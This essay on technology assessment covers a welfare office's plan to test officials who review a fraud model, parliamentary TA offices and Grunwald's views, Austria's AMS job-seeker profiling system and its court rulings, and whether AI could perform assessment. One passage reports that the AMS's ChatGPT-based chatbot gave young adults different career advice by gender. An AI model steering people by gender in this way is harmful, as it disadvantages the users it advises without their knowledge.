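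Feedback is probably the condition that offices neglect most. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), from the Commission's EU Policy Lab, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, and monitoring the results continuously. A welfare office could do this by mixing new claims with old ones whose true outcome investigators have established. Suppose it plants 50 old claims with a wrong recommendation and 50 with a right one, and its officials correct 30 of the wrong ones and wrongly change 2 of the right ones. The correction rate *c* is then 0.6 and the rate of wrong changes *f* is 0.04, a ratio of 15 to 1, so their review raises accuracy as long as the system is right less than about 94% of the time on the cases they see.

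The office would have to spread the planted claims thinly over several months, because people seem to miss more errors when errors are rare. A sample of 100 is also too small to measure *f* precisely, since one more spoiled claim would cut the ratio from 15 to 10 and the threshold from about 94% to about 91%. But even a rough estimate would be better evidence than an official's signature. If the officials failed the test, the office could give them more time or better information and test them again. If they still failed, Green would advise the office to improve the model or stop using it.

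## Technology assessment: how it treats opacity, authority and democratic control

Testing officials in this way shows an office whether they can correct its model, but not whether the government should be sorting claimants by computer at all, which the office has little reason to ask. People who work in technology assessment (TA) raise such questions with parliaments and the public. They research what a technology is likely to do, consult people it would affect, and set out what a government could do about it.

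### From Congress to a network of parliaments

The US Congress set up the first office for technology assessment (TA), the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1972. *Technology Assessment and Ethics of Technology?* (Grunwald and Frigo, 2026) says that TA began because policymakers needed advice, and that the theory came later. The paper is an insider's account in which Giovanni Frigo interviews Armin Grunwald, who has run the German parliament's TA office since 2002 and heads the research institute where Frigo works.

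Congress closed its technology assessment office in 1995. Grunwald compares the news to an earthquake and says he left the field for a few months. By then, European parliaments had set up similar offices, including Germany's in 1990. These offices now share their work through the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network (EPTA). When it published *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* (2024), EPTA had 14 full members and 11 associates. It has members as far away as Japan and Chile.

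The German office has to serve politicians without taking sides. Parliament chooses the subjects, but its contract with the institute that runs the office guarantees that the researchers study them independently. The researchers give members of parliament several options without recommending one. Grunwald calls this being an honest broker and compares it to drawing a map for travellers who will choose their own destination.

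### If-then chains

Grunwald describes an assessment's results as chains of if-then statements. The assessors vouch that each "then" follows from its "if". Whether to accept the "if" is a matter for public debate and for people with a democratic mandate.

The threshold of the welfare office's fraud model is a simple example. Raising it spared about 13 honest people from a flag for each extra fraud the model missed. An assessor could therefore write that the office should raise the threshold if missing a fraud is less than 13 times as bad as flagging an honest person. She can defend that reasoning to any other expert. She has no special standing to say how bad each mistake is, so she leaves that to Parliament. This separates the two kinds of authority that the minister confused when he argued that the most accurate system should decide.

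Technology assessment also addresses hidden assumptions, a kind of opacity that publishing a model's weights would not remove. Grunwald wants assessors to state every assumption behind a result, because hidden ones can be mistaken for facts. A claimant who can't dispute ten million weights can still dispute the assumption that one missed fraud is as bad as 13 false flags.

The division of labour is less clear in practice, because someone has to choose which chains to write. An assessor who compares two thresholds has already assumed that the office will use the model. Grunwald argued in 1999 that nobody can completely separate description from recommendation, since even the choice of terms can reflect values. He recommends continuing to look for alternatives, so that nobody can pretend there is only one option.

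### Democratic by definition

Grunwald also thinks that TA is democratic by nature. He imagines a dictator who orders a careful study of surveillance technology, covering how well it works, whether his opponents could hack it and what side effects it might have for his rule. His reasons for refusing to call this TA are roughly as follows:

1. A proper assessment includes the people whom the technology affects.
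2. The dictator's study excludes the people he wants to watch.
3. So it isn't proper TA, however good its methods are.

The conclusion follows, but only because Grunwald defines technology assessment as inclusive. The argument therefore gives no assurance about any real office, which may call its work "technology assessment" and consult nobody, since the term, as Grunwald himself says, is not a trademark.

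The sociologist Brian Wynne made nearly the opposite charge early in the field's history, accusing TA of being technocratic, meaning that it let experts settle political questions as if they were technical ones. Grunwald replies that the field has since paid much more attention to its independence, and that offering alternatives can even be subversive, because it exposes claims that "there is no alternative" as biased or self-interested. This is a good defence of an assessor who refuses to name a single best solution, but a weaker one if the ministry would be happy with any of the options she offers.

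In *Technology assessment and democratic theories*, Delvenne and Parotte trace the field's ideals to Jürgen Habermas and Benjamin Barber. Habermas wanted people to treat each other as equals and exchange reasons until, ideally, they agree. Barber wanted all citizens to govern themselves in at least some matters, at least some of the time. Assessors tried to put these ideals into practice with events such as consensus conferences, in which citizens deliberate about a technology.

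Delvenne and Parotte think this approach has reached an impasse. Few people accept the invitation, those who do tend to come from an elite, the events cost a lot, and politicians can ignore the results without giving a reason. Most parliamentary offices have since replaced these events with faster, cheaper formats that have less to do with any democratic ideal. If a study has to be inclusive to count as technology assessment, many of today's offices struggle to meet Grunwald's own definition.

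Delvenne and Parotte suggest learning from theorists who value conflict. Chantal Mouffe thinks political conflict never ends and democracy should turn enemies into adversaries who accept each other's right to compete. Noortje Marres thinks a public forms around an issue that affects people, so it makes little sense to invite "the general public". Delvenne and Parotte would have assessors approach people who are already fighting over a technology, such as those who protested against the Hambach open-cast mine in Germany.

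For the welfare office, this could mean talking to claimants who are appealing its decisions. They would know far more about late wages than a random sample of citizens. But they wouldn't represent taxpayers or satisfied claimants, and an assessment office that seemed to side with the appellants might lose the trust of the politicians who fund it.

Delvenne and Parotte report that members of far-right parties have joined the boards of several technology assessment (TA) offices, and ask whether assessors should help any politician with any project. Grunwald believes that TA can't stay neutral towards movements that want to take civil rights away from minorities or abolish inclusive democracy. This position is defensible, but an assessor will find it hard to keep a party's trust as an honest broker if she has publicly opposed it.

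### Sorting job seekers in Austria

In October 2018 Austria's public employment service, the AMS, announced a program that would sort job seekers into three groups by their chances of finding work. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) describes the groups.

| Group | Predicted chance of work | What the AMS planned |
|---|---|---|
| A | Over 66% for at least 3 months' work in the next 7 months | Less support, since they would probably find work anyway |
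| B | Everyone else | Most of the spending on training and other programmes |
| C | Under 25% for at least 6 months' work in the next 2 years | Less support, and supervision by an outside institution |

The AMS said that in its experience expensive programmes did little for groups A and C. Its case for spending most on group B depends on two premises: that the aim is to get the most people into work for the money, and that programmes help group B most. The choice of aim is political, because a country might prefer to help the people who are worst off.

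The second is a factual claim, and a prediction of who will find work can't establish it. Suppose a course would raise one woman's chance from 40% to 50% and another's from 20% to 35%. The second woman would gain more, but the system would put her in group C. The AMS told the newspaper Jungle World that the algorithm was right in 85% of cases. Even perfect accuracy would not have shown whom a course would help.

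### What the assessors could find out

The Institute of Technology Assessment (ITA) at the Austrian Academy of Sciences studied the system with the Vienna University of Technology. The Chamber of Labour, which represents employees, commissioned the study. The project ran from August 2019 to October 2020, according to EPTA's *AMS algorithm*.

The researchers worked mainly from documents. For their first paper, Allhutter and colleagues collected press reports, presentations, technical reports and policy papers from December 2017 to August 2019. They then read a core set closely, including a report by the public auditors, the developer's concept paper and the government's answers to questions in parliament. ITA says the project also used internal AMS documents and studies of similar systems abroad. Studying documents is a good way to discover what a system's designers took for granted, but it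 can't show what advisers do when they see a score.

The AMS used regression, a standard statistical method whose weights an expert can read one by one, so the model's complexity was not the main obstacle to understanding it. Critics complained about a lack of transparency and about how hard it would be for job seekers to correct a decision. The developer's paper did include an illustrative model, in which being female took 0.14 off a person's score and duties to care for others counted only for women. The head of the AMS defended this by saying that such duties hardly affected men's job prospects, and the AMS said that the system captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market.

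We assume that the AMS used logistic regression, which converts a total score into a probability. If the long-term model also gave being female the 0.14 weight, a man with a 26% chance would be in group B, while an otherwise identical woman would have a chance of about 23% and be in group C. Employers may well hire fewer women in her position, so the estimate might be accurate, but the AMS would then spend less on her because of those hiring decisions.

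The same deduction could also help a woman. A man with a 68% chance of finding work soon would be in group A, but an otherwise identical woman would have about 65%, which would put her in group B and entitle her to more support. So we can't tell from the deduction alone whether women would lose overall, because that depends on how many of them are near each threshold. Allhutter and Mager (2021) report in *Ein Algorithmus für Arbeitslosigkeit?* that the system put women with a migration background in the low group much more often than men.

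ITA quotes Johannes Kopf, a member of the AMS board, as saying that the system takes reality into account but "logically it cannot discriminate itself". He conflates the accuracy of a prediction with the fairness of acting on it. A perfectly accurate system could still worsen existing inequality if the AMS used it to withhold training from people whom employers already treat badly.

Allhutter and Mager also criticise the data. The model recorded a health impairment as yes or no, regardless of whether it affected the person's work. Because the model relied on data from past years, it could not respond properly to a sudden change such as the economic crisis at the time of the study.

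### Would advisers have used their discretion?

The AMS meant the score to be a starting point for a conversation. An adviser would decide on the group, and if the job seeker disagreed with her assessment of his chances, she would have to record it. She would also have had relevant information that the system did not consider, such as his motivation, addiction, debts or housing. Overriding a system is most likely to help when the person overriding it has information of this kind.

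Allhutter and Mager nevertheless expected advisers to accept the scores uncritically, because the system would add several new tasks to already short appointments. They did not measure whether advisers did so. Polish counsellors rarely changed the profiles a similar program assigned, which makes the forecast plausible but doesn't confirm it.

ITA recommended measures against discrimination and enough openness about the system and its data for others to evaluate it. It also recommended rights of access and objection for job seekers, public consultations, and training for both advisers and job seekers. *How fair is the AMS Algorithm?* (Mager and Allhutter, 2021), a short dossier on the project, also calls for transparency, a right to appeal and public participation. The study's evidence supports the demand for openness better than the demand for training, because the researchers did not observe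 advisers or test whether training improved their decisions.

### Five years in the courts

Austria's data protection authority banned the system in August 2020, effective January 2021, unless the AMS could show a suitable legal basis by then. It accepted that advisers made the final decision under internal guidelines, but objected that those guidelines did not bind the AMS and that in some cases an adviser might rely on the score alone. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban in December 2020, citing the guidelines and the advisers' training.

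Three years later the country's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), overturned that ruling. It applied the EU court's two-week-old SCHUFA judgment and held that the score could itself count as an automated decision if it largely determined a person's group, even if an adviser had the formal power to decide. The judges accepted that the law described the AMS's task clearly enough to justify processing the data, but found nothing in the AMS's own statute that would permit an automated decision. They sent the case back because the lower court had not established which other factors affected the choice of group, or how much.

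In September 2025 the lower court again ruled for the AMS, because advisers kept full authority to decide and could use other information to override the system (Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025)). According to The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool*, the ban had forced the AMS to delete everything in autumn 2020, at a loss of about €2.5 million. The tool therefore no longer existed, although Eurofound describes the ruling as supporting its continued use. Kopf said the AMS would not revive the system.

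The 2025 ruling doesn't refute the assessors' forecast, because the court relied on the authority advisers had, while the assessors predicted how advisers would use it. Nationwide use never began, so nobody found out whether the forecast was right. The AMS could have gathered some evidence during its test phase by hiding the scores from some advisers.

### What assessors have said about AI since

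ITA returned to the subject in March 2025 with a dossier on automation in social administration across Europe. In ITA's *When algorithms decide on social welfare* (2025), Doris Allhutter argues that such automation follows a technical logic and neglects its social and political consequences. She says that transparency and institutional strategies are essential for holding state bodies to their duties. *AI for decision support* (2024), a special topic in the technology assessment journal *TATuP*, covers similar concerns in healthcare, the legal system and border control, and reviews attempts to regulate AI.

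The 2024 EPTA report is broader, with nineteen members describing how their countries were dealing with AI in elections, in parliaments and public services, and in lawmaking. The members advise caution about automating decisions that affect people's lives, and report that governments mostly still avoid it. They also want governments to say clearly what officials may use AI for, build enough expertise of their own to avoid depending on private companies, and settle what counts as bias and who is responsible before a service starts.

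The evidence behind this advice is mostly examples, which help a legislator learn what other countries have tried but are less useful for learning what worked. One example again comes from the AMS, which in 2023 launched a chatbot built on ChatGPT to answer questions about occupations, pay and training. Critics called it deficient, insecure and biased, and it gave young adults different career advice depending on their gender. The chatbot is harder to challenge than the sorting program, because a young woman it steers away from engineering has no decision to appeal against and may never learn that it advised a young man differently.

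Most of the countries have guidelines that encourage officials to label their use of AI, oversee the systems and handle data securely. Luxembourg's parliament goes further, requiring any use of AI to add measurable value and saying that replacing workers should never be the main purpose. The Dutch government also goes further, requiring assessments of a system's effects and data protection before any public body uses generative AI. The Dutch requirement is the closest to Green's proposal that agencies should have to justify a system in advance. But a written assessment can still rest on the assumption that the person overseeing the system will catch its mistakes.

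### Could an AI system do the assessing?

Parliaments have begun to use AI themselves. In France, according to EPTA, a language model summarises amendments to bills and assigns them to the right committee and ministry. This used to take one person six to ten hours and now takes 15 minutes. Technology assessors also spend much of their time reading and summarising, so a parliament might question whether it still needs assessors.

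Grunwald answers that AI can simulate TA but can't do it. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Assessors have to imagine futures that differ from the past, but an AI system has only data from the past and can only extend the patterns in it.
2. They have to include the people affected, but a system can only make up what those people would say.
3. They have to judge what is relevant, including faint early signs of trouble, but a system mainly goes by what is most frequent in its data.
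4. Other people must be able to trace how they reached their results, but nobody can trace a system's output back to its data.
5. So what a system produces is only a simulation of TA.

The first premise looks weak today, because human assessors have no data from the future either. Grunwald says that people can think against the data of the past, but AI systems can also produce things that were not in their data, as Claude did when it found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Lean's community certified in November 2026. Proving a theorem is different from foreseeing how a welfare office will change, and a model can write ten scenarios for the office and still be a poor judge of which one deserves a minister's attention. But that would be a reason to test its judgement against human assessors', and the source of its data doesn't show that its judgement is poor.

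Mager and Allhutter had similarly objected that the AMS algorithm assumed future events can be derived from past observations. The objection was stronger in that case because a fixed regression model can't take account of a pandemic until somebody recalculates it, whereas a language model with access to the news can at least process reports of one.

The second premise is much harder to dismiss. An invented job seeker has no interests and can't complain that the assessors misunderstood her, but an AI system can also interview real people, as the one in the experiment by Fulay and colleagues did. A parliament could hear from 10,000 benefit claimants in this way, far more than could attend a consensus conference. But the software couldn't give the claimants a reason to think that anyone with power will listen.

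ITA's own study is also a problem for this premise. ITA lists document analysis and comparison with systems in other countries as its methods, but not interviews with job seekers. If every assessment had to include the people affected, this one might not count as TA. It seems more sensible to require the process as a whole to include them, from choosing the subject to deciding what to do, than to require this of every report.

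The third premise probably described older systems more accurately than current ones. Someone can now tell an AI agent to search 50,000 complaints for a problem that only three people mention, which few assessors would have time to do. A model may still give too little weight to subjects that people rarely write about. For example, it might list every familiar concern about facial recognition but omit employers who pay wages late.

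Grunwald partly undermines his own case on the fourth premise. He says the quality of an assessment's argument depends on whether each "then" follows from its "if". A reader can check that without knowing who or what wrote the argument, much as volunteers checked the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis without following Claude's search for it.

Nobody can tell from a valid chain of reasoning why its author left out a particular alternative. A model's or a human assessor's explanation of that choice may be unreliable. But a parliamentary committee can call in the assessor, who has a reputation to lose, and ask why she never considered doing without the system.

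So Grunwald's argument supports keeping people to choose the alternatives, hear from those affected and answer to parliament for the result, but it doesn't establish that people must do the analysis. His own view is close to this, since he sees AI as a tool and would welcome its help with statistics and simulating possible futures. An assessment office that used AI should probably do more than label the output, as most guidelines recommend. If the office, the ministry and the parliament all summarised the evidence with the same model, they could all miss the same problem.

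### Influence and timing

Assessors find it hard to show that their work changes anything. Delvenne and Parotte list the difficulty of measuring impact among the problems that participatory TA has had since its origins. Grunwald says that just raising a question can have an effect. His example is his office's study of blackouts, which he says made an impact before the office had published any results. That may be true, but he is describing his own office and doesn't say what changed.

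The Austrian case is also hard to judge. Allhutter and colleagues published their first paper in February 2020, the authority imposed its ban in August, and the project ended in October. The researchers may have influenced the authority, but civil rights organisations had also protested against the system, and the authority gave legal reasons for its decision.

Timing is another problem for assessors, who would always be too early or too late according to the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge. The dilemma is that a government can easily change a technology early on, when it doesn't yet know what the consequences will be. By the time it knows, people have spent so much money and effort on the technology that changing it is no longer practical.

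Grunwald replies that this is a false choice, because most assessment happens somewhere in between. When a technology is little more than a promise, assessors can clarify what people mean by it and why they want it. Later they can compare scenarios, and later still examine particular designs. They should not base firm political advice on speculation.

The Austrian study fits this reply well. The AMS had published its groups and an example model before the study began, so the researchers could examine them. The AMS had not yet made the system compulsory, so the authority could still stop it. The €2.5 million loss was small compared with what the Dutch and Australian governments have paid to people harmed by their schemes.

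Assessors don't always have that much time. The Austrian project took about 14 months, and an office could now replace its language model several times in that period. If officials start using a chatbot from their own accounts, there may be no announcement for assessors to respond to. Grunwald admits that careful assessment takes time and that, with faster innovation, it could always come too late.

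Assessors can partly avoid this by studying the task as well as the product. In 2025 Kopf said that one would probably now use AI instead of the earlier regression, so ITA's criticism of particular weights is out of date. But any new system for sorting job seekers would raise the same questions about how long an adviser has for each person, how a job seeker can object, and what help people with the lowest scores still get. Assessors could ask the AMS those questions before it chooses a supplier.
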